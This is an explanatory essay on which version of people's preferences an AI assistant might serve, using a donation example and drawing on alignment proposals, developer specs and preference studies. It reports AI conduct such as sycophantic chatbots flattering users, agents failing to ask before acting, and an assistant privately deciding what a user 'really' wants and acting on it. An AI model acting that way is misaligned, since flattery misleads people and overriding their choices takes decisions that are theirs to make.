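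Somebody must also choose the starting procedure. Yudkowsky proposes that this procedure determine which procedure people would prefer according to their extrapolated volitions, then rewrite or replace itself to match. The programmers would then need only a satisfactory starting point. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting points may lead to different final procedures, each of which would select itself if run. If they do, the programmers' choice could determine the outcome, just as the choice between immersion and detachment could decide where the woman's money goes.

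Arbital describes the goal as ideal for a superintelligence that people already know how to align, but far too difficult for a first attempt. Even the instruction to "know more" needs interpretation. Arbital recommends starting with an AI that performs a limited task.

### Asking only the next question

*One-step hypothetical preferences*, an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, proposes a much smaller extrapolation. The AI estimates how people would judge a problem on first meeting it, while changing them as little as possible. In simplified notation:

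J(q) = the judgement the person would form if q were the first such prompt they met that week

Here q is a brief prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or an item on television. The person has to think about it but doesn't have to answer. Nobody could try every possible prompt on someone, so the AI has to estimate J. It considers only the first prompt because a long series of questions could lead the person to new values, and the AI should report their values rather than change them.

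A one-step hypothetical is a question about something a person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. A question about the person's taste in music would instead bring to mind a preference they already have. Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals the first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition. The AI asks what the person would think about a new problem, without making them any smarter.

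Suppose the assistant imagines 100 short messages telling her that the shelter has closed, that the next town's shelter has plenty of money, and that the clinic needs help. If it estimates that she would choose the clinic after reading 90 of them, it can be reasonably confident in that choice. But if she would choose the clinic whenever the message described a dog and the national charity whenever it gave figures, her answer depends on how the information is presented. Armstrong regards the pattern of such contradictions as useful evidence, and here it gives the assistant a good reason to show her both the description of the dog and the figures.

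A person is more likely to recognize the result of this method as their own than the result of full idealization. The result is also easier to check, because the assistant can send the woman one of the imagined messages and compare her answer with its prediction, whereas nobody can ask her fully informed self. Checking would be slow, though, because each real question uses up that week's first prompt.

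The drawback of one-step hypotheticals is that people keep most of their present faults. The woman would still give too much weight to photographs of sad dogs. More seriously, a slaveholder's first reaction to a question about slavery would probably express the prejudices of the time. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extrapolate far enough that people would realize that something they consider normal is a terrible wrong. One-step hypotheticals would often miss that realization, and missing it matters more for a permanent decision about humanity's future than for a monthly donation.

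### Letting people choose their own idealization

The woman may want a bigger improvement than one step allows, or a different kind. For Franklin and colleagues, which improvement to aim for depends on her second-order preferences. If she wishes that photographs didn't sway her, her assistant should ask what she would want if they didn't. Someone who prefers to trust strong feelings isn't obviously making a mistake, since Franklin and colleagues cite research that found emotional decisions to be more consistent than unemotional ones.

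But second-order preferences can conflict too. The woman may wish to be less easily moved by photographs and also wish to remain warm-hearted and responsive to animals in distress. A third-order preference might resolve the conflict, and Franklin and colleagues identify one that many people seem to have, a desire for their ethics to be consistent. But consistency would require her to give up one of the wishes and wouldn't determine which. She probably has no fourth-order preferences to decide between them, so in practice the regress is short but may end without an answer.

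The assistant could instead weigh the different levels of preference against one another. Suppose her love of local animals counts 6 points towards the clinic, and her second-order wish to resist photographs counts 4 points towards the hens. The assistant would choose the clinic if both levels had equal weight, and the hens if second-order preferences counted more than 1.5 times as much. Someone has to set that ratio, and she is unlikely to have a view on it.

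Second-order preferences also change, and an assistant could change them itself. If it sent the woman a weekly table of animals helped per dollar, she might come to wish she cared less about her own town. Franklin and colleagues therefore add "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how one's preferences form. They cite the philosopher Colburn's argument that unconscious influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. By this standard, manipulation and induced addiction interfere with autonomy, but learning doesn't.

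This addition rules out brainwashing even when the victim ends up grateful, because the process violates preferences the victim held beforehand. The weekly tables are harder to judge because the woman can see them and knows what they are for, but may not notice how much the repetition affects her.

Second-order preferences are probably more useful for ruling methods out than for choosing one. An assistant that knows how the woman feels about sad photographs should not use one to get her decision. It may still be left with several acceptable methods that give different results.

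### Doing the job properly

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects the assumption behind all these proposals, that an AI should aim to satisfy the right version of people's preferences. Two of its four authors, Franklin and Ashton, also worked on the paper about meta-preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should help negotiate them. The user's preferences still matter because serving the user is part of an assistant's role, but the role's norms determine which preferences the assistant may act on, and how.

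A comparison with a human bookkeeper suggests how this would apply to the shelter case. If a client's favourite charity closed, a good bookkeeper would stop the payment, tell the client and perhaps suggest alternatives. Even a bookkeeper who felt sure the client would choose the clinic would not send it the money, because picking charities isn't part of the job. On this view, the woman's assistant should hold the $200 and message her, whether it is 55% or 95% sure of her choice. Under the earlier calculation about the value of asking, by contrast, a sufficiently confident assistant would go ahead without messaging her.

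The answer would change if she had asked the assistant to manage a yearly budget for animal causes and report every few months. Its role would then resemble that of a grants officer at a foundation, and it could fund the clinic without asking.

Following norms negotiated for its role spares the assistant from choosing between improved versions of the user, and it makes the assistant's conduct easier to predict. It also gives other people some protection, since the role can forbid things the user wants. The main difficulty is that AI assistants are new and nobody has settled the norms for them. Agreement may be hard to reach because people differ so much in what they would hand over to an AI. The norms also may not cover a new case, and the assistant would then still have to extrapolate, this time from what the people who negotiated them would have said.

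### What developers tell their models

For now, developers write many of the norms for AI assistants. OpenAI publishes its guidance as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 version, that models must understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons to Claude, because rigid rules can work badly in unanticipated situations, but it keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviours.

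Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new passage on how closely models should follow instructions. OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, because it is least useful in cases that users didn't anticipate. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI also objects to a model that privately decides what future society should choose. A model that pursued humanity's extrapolated volition on its own initiative would be making that kind of decision.

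OpenAI still wants its models to consider a user's ideal preferences, including how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For instance, a model can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made", and it defers to the user on what to do.

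Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, while caring about their long-term well-being. It mentions reflection mainly when discussing reliance on Claude, where it matters whether people would endorse that reliance on reflection.

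| Rule | Developer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations and memories to understand what the user intends | OpenAI | Prediction |
| Attend to underlying goals and unstated standards | Anthropic | Prediction |
| Check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection | OpenAI | Idealization, then deference |
| Consider whether people would endorse their reliance on the AI | Anthropic | Idealization |
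| Seek clarification when needed, or offer a safer alternative | OpenAI | Deference or conservatism |
| Pause for confirmation before a destructive action | Anthropic | Deference |
| On long tasks, avoid costly waits by making choices clear and reversible | Anthropic | Prediction, limited by conservatism |

The rule on past conversations comes from a new Model Spec subsection on context, described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also warns models not to overgeneralize from a user's history or let it override the details of a request. Given that warning, one $50 gift to the food bank would be a weak reason to redirect the woman's money there.

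If the woman can answer, both sets of rules favour telling her about the clinic and waiting for her decision. If she can't, Anthropic's preference for reversible choices favours keeping the money until she can. OpenAI's rules on caution have changed somewhat. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflicted. It also gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file, and advised models to work out which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version makes the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could previously override, a default that users can explicitly set aside.

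Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email may be one of them, since most people can imagine regretting it. The choice between the clinic and the hens is much harder, because the woman could regret either one even after careful reflection.

Yudkowsky's essay suggests an objection to the rule that the user's decision stands. He imagines a genie that tries to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing. If the wish is fatal, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting Fred. OpenAI has separate rules against serious harm, which should rule out the worst requests. When a $200 donation is at stake, it seems reasonable to leave the decision to the woman, even if she makes a mistake.

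Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that AI systems will follow them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and the agents in the earlier tests often failed to ask when they should have. Even an assistant that followed OpenAI's rule perfectly would have some influence over where the woman's money went, because it can't tell her everything about every charity and has to decide which facts to raise and how to present them. If it described the old man's dog and left out the hens, she would probably choose the clinic.

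## Whether people want their ideal preferences served

Both developers' rules assume that people sometimes want an AI to consider what they would think on reflection. That assumption is hard to test because no experimenter can consult a fully informed version of anyone. Psychologists instead ask people what they ideally want, which is a much weaker standard. The woman in the shelter case might say that she would ideally give $400 a month, but that answer can't show that she would choose the veterinary clinic if she knew more. Her answer may also be unreliable in the same ways as other stated preferences. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that people often can't explain what they prefer.

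### Articles people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct experiment. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked them to rate how much they would "ACTUALLY" want to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. The researchers used these ratings to train models that predict both kinds of preference from a person's interest in other articles.

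Next, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the posts, and the system recommended one of ten articles they hadn't seen. Participants were randomly assigned to get the article they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or one picked at random. The first method was more likely to recommend a story about a salacious paternity scandal, and the second an article of personal finance tips. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom these two methods chose different articles. The scores are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

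| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

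Serving people's ideal preferences made them feel better off by roughly 0.37 standard deviations but reduced their enjoyment by roughly 0.26. It increased their willingness to pay and their desire to use the service again by only about 0.1 each.

The first row is less encouraging than the rest. People could choose either the recommended article or a random one from the same ten, and 60% of those offered their ideal article chose the random one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that the researchers could compare reactions. The experiment didn't ask people which kind of preference they wanted a recommendation service to follow, so it shows that many people valued the results of ideal targeting, but not that they would choose it.

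Ideal targeting also had a fairly easy test, because serving people's ideals meant giving up little of what they actually wanted. Among people in the training study whose two recommendations would have differed, the article chosen for their ideal preferences scored 14.8 points higher on the 100-point ideal scale than the one chosen for their actual preferences, and only 4.4 points lower on the actual scale. A smoker who would ideally quit would have to give up much more.

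Before reading, people offered their ideal article expected to benefit more than people offered the other kind, by 0.69 points. After reading, the difference was 0.71 points, so learning what was in the article didn't weaken its advantage. This suggests that these ideals might survive better information, although two minutes with one article is far from full information.

### Feeds that follow what users say

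Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time, so they rely on revealed preferences. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares these with stated preferences. For each of 806 Twitter users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Users then said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Answering gave them a moment to think, which people rarely take while scrolling, though the question didn't mention ideals.

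Users rated the tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm only slightly higher overall than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Yet in Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the site when the algorithm picked their tweets.

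Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. This simulated feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side and tweets by the user's political opponents. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Better-informed users might not want this feed, since people who rarely see their opponents' tweets can't easily tell what they are missing.

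When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without political hostility, the feed contained far less of it and no longer leaned further towards the user's own side. The users had expressed no preference between the tied tweets, so this change reflected the researchers' idea of a good feed. Nobody used either feed. With a larger pool of tweets, the algorithm might also have found civil opponents whom users were happy to read.

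Different kinds of behaviour can also suggest opposite values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values their feeds expressed. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm tended to promote values that they ranked lower (−0.15), although in a second sample this held only for Democrats. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. An algorithm that treats angry replies as a sign of interest will show people more posts that make them angry. However, the evidence on replies is limited, since only 149 participants provided usable data on engagement.

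### Choosing the AI that flatters

The last study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* seems to be evidence against the idea that people want their ideal preferences served. Five hundred Americans each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled AI systems. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one questioned their reasoning. When asked which system they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views. These participants were more likely than the others to say that their chosen system had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

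The improved self that philosophers describe would correct a person's mistakes. The challenging AI came closest to doing that, but most people didn't choose it. If they don't want criticism from a chatbot, they may not want an assistant to act on the views of a wiser self who disagrees with them.

But the participants said whom they wanted to keep talking to, which is close to what Khambatta and colleagues call an actual preference. Nobody asked which AI they would ideally use. In a separate study, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted when discussing a personal situation. Those asked about an AI rated emotional support as much less important (by 0.77 standard deviations) than did those asked about someone close to them, while the two groups valued practical advice about equally. What people say they want from an AI seems to differ from what makes them want to continue a conversation,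 although different people took part in the two studies.

The participants also didn't know that in the researchers' three-week experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Someone who knew this might choose differently, and might want an assistant that considered the long-term effect. But the difference is small, and a person who has just lost a parent could reasonably want comfort even after careful reflection. Preferences may also depend on the subject, since Conlon and Schwardmann found no preference for sycophantic advice across 30 kinds of decision.

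The choice experiment is therefore better evidence that people's wants conflict than that people have considered idealization and rejected it. It also doesn't show that they want an AI to resolve the conflict in favour of their ideals. A follow-up could tell half the participants about the three-week results, then ask everyone which AI they would like to continue with and which they would ideally use. It could also ask which of those two answers a company should follow.

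### A better self who shares one's values

People who want an AI to serve their better self tend to assume that this self is good by their own standards. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's "true self", the deepest part of who that person is, in behaviour that they consider morally good.

Oxford's Uehiro blog describes Knobe's example of Mark Pierpont, a man torn between his homosexual orientation and his Christian convictions. Given the same facts about him, observers who see nothing wrong with homosexuality tend to regard his orientation as the real Pierpont, while those who disapprove of it tend to pick his convictions.

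*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of the original studies with 803 Americans and again found that people attribute good changes to a person's true self more often than bad ones. In a case about alcoholism, 65% of participants thought a change for the better came from the true self, but only 35% thought so of a change for the worse. The difference was smaller on average, with participants attributing 2.72 of four good changes and 2.14 of four bad ones to the true self. In a case about a boss, they attributed the bad change to the true self more often than the good one.

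Politics had a larger effect than in the original study. Participants rated how much a change showed the person's true self emerging, on a nine-point scale. The liberal changes included a climate change denier coming to support the environment, and the conservative ones included an atheist becoming religious.

| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
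| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

According to *The True Self*, a review by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, people believe that the true self is good, both in themselves and in others. Studies in Russia, Singapore and Colombia also found this belief.

People commonly believe in a true self in this sense, whereas a fully informed self is a philosopher's construction that might want something the actual person finds repellent. Someone who agrees to have an AI serve their ideal preferences may be picturing their true self and expecting reflection to confirm what they already think. Developers could make a similar mistake about their users. A liberal engineer who asked what a conservative user wants deep down would probably come up with something fairly liberal.

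### How much people expect to change

People may also underestimate how much their values will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten values, such as success and security. Some then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. On the whole, people of a given age expected their values to change less over the next decade than people ten years older remembered theirs changing over that same decade of life. The gap was smaller among older people but didn't disappear.

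The same bias might cost people money. In another study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others would pay only $80 to see the band they loved ten years ago in the coming week.

Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that nobody followed these people to see how much they changed, so their predictions may have been accurate and their memories wrong. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues could compare their results with a separate survey that had measured Americans twice, about ten years apart. People remembered about as much change as that survey found, but predicted less. Quoidbach and colleagues made no such check for values. Jarrett also doubts the concert comparison, because people looking back may have already seen their old favourite band many times or disliked its later albums.

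Another objection concerns the predictions themselves. The writer Berreby reports the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's point that someone can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose each of a person's five favourite things has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. The best guess for each one is "the same", but on average two will change, and the chance that at least one does is:

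1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

Similarly, if someone thinks security may come to matter either more or less to them, their best prediction is today's rating. Quoidbach and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking 1,163 people directly how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change. People again expected less change than they remembered. But that result still depends on memory, and it doesn't measure change in values specifically.

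Later research hasn't settled the matter. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction*, compared Americans' predictions of their life satisfaction with their later answers and found that most people had been accurate or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. They attribute the disagreement to Harris and Busseri's use of the sample's average, which can hold steady while some people become more satisfied and others less. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, found that Americans rate personality as more stable than nearly every other characteristic they were asked about, but records of 166,971 people show that personality changes as much as many of those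 characteristics. That study covered traits rather than values, and beliefs about people in general rather than about the respondents themselves. The pattern may be partly cultural. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less than they had in the past, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

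The evidence on values is a gap between how much change people remember and how much they predict, mostly in Western samples. If people expect too little change, someone who tells an assistant to follow what they would want after years of thought may be agreeing to a bigger departure from their present values than they imagine. A later self isn't necessarily an ideal one, because people don't become better informed just by growing older. Still, an assistant shouldn't treat a stated ideal as permanent. If the woman says this year that she would ideally give $400 a month, the assistant should ask again before relying on that answer in five years.

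### Paternalism and chosen ideals

An AI that offers finance tips to someone who would rather read about a paternity scandal looks paternalistic. Adults are entitled to make choices they will regret, and a system that steers them towards something better puts its judgement above theirs. If it does so without telling them, they can't object.

Khambatta and colleagues reply that efforts to nudge people towards better choices usually depend on a designer who decides what is best for everyone, but an AI can learn what each person ideally wants and nudge them towards that. If the person chose the ideal, the AI isn't imposing it, just as a phone isn't imposing anything when it hides celebrity gossip because its owner told it to.

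The reply works well for that man, but less well for the experiment's participants, who never told the system their ideals. The system inferred those ideals from which articles they wanted to read now or save for later, using patterns learned from 898 other people. The ideals also weren't very individual. In the training study, choosing an article for each person instead of giving everyone the most popular one raised actual preference ratings by 6.6 points but ideal ratings by only 3.2. The models may have been worse at personalizing ideals, or people may share many ideals, or they may report the ideals they think they ought to have. If either of the last two is true, a system that serves those ideals is closer to the designer who decides for everyone.

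People can also have an ideal without wanting anyone to enforce it. The woman could sincerely say she would ideally give $400 a month and still be furious if her assistant doubled the payment. She might want encouragement or a yearly reminder, or she might want to be left alone to fall short. An assistant can't tell which of these she wants from her ideal alone, so it has to ask.

Even a clear instruction can conflict with what a person wants later. Suppose the man who hid celebrity gossip on Monday wants to read some on Friday. If he can switch the filter off at once, he keeps control, but the filter won't help when he most needs it. If he can't, he is bound by Monday's choice, even though he may have changed his mind for good reasons. He could avoid some of this problem by deciding on Monday how hard the filter should be to remove, for instance by making any change take effect the next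 day.

Khambatta and colleagues would let users set how often an algorithm suggests each kind of content. The researchers who studied sycophancy doubt that such choices are enough, because most of their participants chose the flattering AI when they had alternatives. They expect that preventing sycophancy will depend mainly on changing the models. Such changes are harder to defend as serving people's own ideals, since they take away the AI that most participants chose, and nobody asked the participants what they would ideally have. The changes are easier to defend where flattery also harms other people, and the sycophantic AI did give more self-focused and less considerate advice than the others. A company could also make the neutral AI the default and let users ask for more encouragement.

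The argument that people chose their ideals applies only to ideals they can already state. An assistant that sent the woman's donation to the veterinary clinic because it thought she would want that if she knew more could be right about her, but it couldn't justify this by saying that she had chosen it.

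## What people say AI should follow when society disagrees

So far the woman's assistant has had to satisfy only her, but other AI systems affect people who want opposite things. An AI that helps a government write its abortion law can't follow everyone's values, because the country gets only one law. But people who disagree about abortion might still agree on a reflection procedure, which is a process such as long thought, debate or a vote whose result they would follow instead of their current opinions. Coherent extrapolated volition is an elaborate example. Three surveys of Americans offer some evidence on whether ordinary people would accept simpler procedures.

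### Seven ways to settle a moral dispute

In the first survey for *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) asked roughly 1,000 online workers for their views on eight moral questions, including abortion, eating meat and closed borders. As expected, the workers disagreed. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed.

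More information would apparently not have led respondents to agree. Most of those who saw nothing immoral in early abortion said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. The researchers had asked earlier respondents what would matter to them before choosing which facts to ask about, but they may still have missed the facts that people's views depend on. Over 80% of respondents also thought it unlikely that they would change their moral views within ten years. Research on the end of history illusion suggests that people may underestimate such changes, but most of these respondents also remembered no change on most of the questions over the previous ten years.

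Respondents then said how far they agreed with seven statements about where good policy comes from. According to these statements, a good social policy is one that:

- a representative body creates, such as an elected government
- a team of world-class experts creates
- maximizes happiness
- most people consent to
- the respondent's friends and family agree with
- comes from thinking "really long" about the issue
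- results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree

Not all of these are procedures. Maximizing happiness is a standard, and somebody would still have to work out which policy meets it.

Respondents rated the statements in four scenarios:

1. The researchers gave no details about the society.
2. In a "good future society", everyone is much smarter than the smartest people today and better educated than today's professors. Everyone has enough to live on, considers all perspectives, and wants to find the best solution.
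3. The same future society reaches the opposite of the respondent's own view.
4. The same future society reaches the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion in particular.

In the first scenario, people on average agreed mildly or strongly with five of the seven statements and were closer to neutral about experts and about friends and family. Democracy had the most support. Support rose in the second scenario, fell in the third and fell further in the fourth. Even in the fourth, average support stayed positive for every statement except the one about friends and family.

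Thinking for a long time is the closest of the seven to idealization, and support for it barely differed between the first two scenarios. The researchers suggest that people expect long thought to improve values no matter who does it, whereas the quality of a vote or debate depends on who takes part.

### Accepting an unwelcome answer

The result for the fourth scenario is surprising, since many of the same people said that evidence wouldn't change their minds about abortion. It may also be weaker than it looks. A positive average can hide a large group of opponents. Suppose mild agreement scores 1 and strong disagreement scores −2. If 70% of people mildly agree with a procedure and 30% strongly disagree, the average is:

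0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1

Almost a third of the country would then strongly reject the procedure, and the dispute would not end unless they accepted it.

The question was also about policy, while people's original answers were about morality. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong may still believe the law should allow it, and would give up little by accepting a procedure that reached the same conclusion. It is also easier to agree that debate produces good policy than to obey a particular law that results from it.

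Respondents may also have supported the procedures because they expected the results to favor their own views. Most thought each procedure would produce results a bit closer to their own view than current opinion is. For every procedure, people who expected this more strongly tended to support the procedure more, but the correlations were all below 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 would mean expectations accounted for a quarter (0.5²) of the variation in support, so Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that expecting a favorable result can't explain all the support.

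That conclusion is probably right, but the correlations are poor evidence for it. A correlation measures differences between people, so it could be zero even if everyone supported the procedures because they expected to win. The third and fourth scenarios are a better test because respondents learned in them that they had lost. Support fell, as it would if people had supported the procedures partly because they expected to win, but it mostly did not turn into opposition.

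### Questions designed to lower support

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe then ran a second survey to try to disprove their own result. They randomly assigned people to different versions of the questions and compared the answers with those from the first survey.

| Change to the question | Support for the procedures |
|---|---|
| Reversed the order of the answer options | About the same |
| Asked how good the result would be, instead of whether people agreed | About the same |
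| Reminded people to answer truthfully | About the same |
| Said the result would contradict the respondent on abortion | Lower |
| Gave the decision-makers different political views from the respondent | Lower |
| Gave the decision-makers different moral views from the respondent | Lower |
| Reminded people that humans have flaws | Lower |
| Replaced the people of the good future society with "benevolent AIs" | Much lower |

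The second row matters most for judging the reliability of the first survey. People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, and this could have produced the support for all seven procedures. But support hardly changed when respondents rated quality instead, with no statement to agree with. The tendency to agree is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though people may still lean towards the favourable end of any scale.

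The table rows about decision-makers with different views are more worrying for anyone who hopes a procedure will settle disputes. In a divided country, any real parliament or expert panel includes many people whose beliefs a given citizen rejects. The first survey asked about a good future society, so respondents could imagine wise people who resembled themselves.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe interpret the last row as showing that people trust human decision-makers much more than AI ones. They suggest people will hand power to a procedure as long as trustworthy humans control it. However, more changed between the two versions than they acknowledge. In the human version, everybody in the society was wise and well-meaning, whereas in the AI version, AIs made all the decisions, so ordinary people had lost their say. Respondents could have objected to that even if they believed the AIs were benevolent.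 It is also unclear how respondents understood an "elected government" in a society where every decision-maker is an AI.

### Instructions for an assistant, an adviser and a robot

The third survey, which the same researchers published in March 2023, asked directly about AI. Another 1,000 Americans read about three imaginary systems, all smarter than any human. The first was a personal assistant that might advise on whether an abortion is morally acceptable or buy furniture with the user's credit card. The second was a government adviser that could draft laws, and the third was a robot that companies or individuals could buy as an employee. The survey described each system as "neither good nor evil" and very good at carrying out the intent of its instructions.

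Respondents rated five possible instructions. Some questions asked which instructions the AI should have, and others asked how much people would trust an AI that had them. *Aligned with who?*, a forum post about the results, gives this overall order:

| Place | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Think about many possible outcomes and do what the AI believes will be best for society |
| 2 (tied) | Ask a wide range of people what they prefer |
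| 2 (tied) | Do what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think |
| 4 | Follow only the values of the people using the AI |
| 5 | Do whatever the company that made the AI wants |

Following the company's wishes was unpopular in every case, especially when the question was about trust. Following users' own values was popular for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser. That makes sense, because a government adviser's users are officials whose decisions affect everyone else.

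The first instruction's wording is very attractive because few people would object to the best outcome for society, and it leaves open whose idea of "best" the AI would use. A personal assistant that followed it literally would behave strangely. If someone asked for furniture, it might buy the cheapest sofa and give the rest of the budget to charity. Respondents probably had something milder in mind, such as an assistant that avoids harming others.

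*Aligned with who?* points out that people in the second survey disliked benevolent AIs as decision-makers, yet the favourite instruction in the third leaves the most to the AI's own judgement. It suggests that this conflict may come from the second survey's society, in which AIs decided everything, or may just be noise. The third survey's systems also worked for someone, such as a government that could ignore its adviser or an owner who could presumably dismiss a robot.

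### A very long time to think

The option for an AI to act as users would after very long thought tied for second, ahead of following users' current values. This was the closest any of these surveys came to testing whether people want an AI to follow an idealized version of each person's values. It is some of the best direct evidence that people might want their assistants to look beyond what they currently value, but it is still weak.

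Part of the lead over users' values may come from the government adviser, where users' values did badly. People could easily want officials to think for longer without wanting their own assistant to second-guess them. The two instructions also differed in more than the time for thought. Only the one about users' values included the word "solely", which may have made people think of selfish users.

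Respondents were also judging instructions about "the people using the assistant", who would mostly be strangers. Research on the true self suggests that people expect others to be good deep down, and judge what is good by their own standards. Respondents may therefore have hoped that long thought would lead other users to agree with them. To test whether people want idealization for themselves, researchers could ask, "Should your assistant do what you say, or what it thinks you would say after a year of thought?" They could add the option of asking the user first, which none of the five instructions included.

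Philosophers also have improvements in mind other than thinking for longer. If the woman in the shelter case thought for a year but never learned that the veterinary clinic was about to close, she still wouldn't choose the clinic.

All three surveys recruited paid online workers, and the first sample did not represent the country. The third survey describes AI that nobody had used, and in four trial runs the answers showed that people had misunderstood what it could do. The researchers rewrote the description until people understood it, but the final version assumed that the AI would not make many of the mistakes real systems make, such as misreading instructions. The researchers also collected the answers before the release of ChatGPT. People who have since seen a chatbot make confident mistakes might put less faith in what an AI "believes" they would do, while people who are happy using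 one every day might put more.

Hobbhahn and colleagues take the surveys as mild support for building AI that follows procedures for resolving moral conflict instead of particular moral beliefs. The evidence suggests that many Americans find the idea acceptable in principle. It gives less reason to expect the losing side to accept a particular result, especially one decided by people on the other side or by an AI.

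### Judging which values are wiser

The surveys asked people whether they approved of hypothetical procedures, but Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) carried one out in *What are human values*. They wanted a way to choose values for AI because following the user's intent isn't always enough. For example, an AI could faithfully help someone win votes for a political party in ways that cause harm.

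Their method, moral graph elicitation, has two stages. In one test case, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for help:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how ChatGPT should respond, and asks what the participant would pay attention to in choosing a good response. The answers become that participant's values.
2. Participants compare values that other people gave. For each pair, they judge whether someone who moved from the first value to the second would become wiser in this situation. An algorithm combines the judgements into a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than which, and finds the wisest.

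The first stage is meant to find what people care about beneath their slogans. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they paid attention to whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience, or connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Someone who supports abortion rights could agree that these things matter.

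The second stage can give a different result from a vote. In an invented example, 60 of 100 participants want ChatGPT to offer clear moral guidance, and 40 want it to help the girl find someone who has faced the same choice. Moral guidance would win a vote by 60 to 40. But if 35 of the 60 also think that moving to the other value would make a person wiser, the other value wins by 75 to 25. Those 35 people have a second-order preference: they think a value other than their own should count for more. The method relies on improvements that people recognize now, rather than on an AI's prediction of what they would want under better conditions.

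In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked wisest. The values of people with relevant experience tended to rank higher in the graph.

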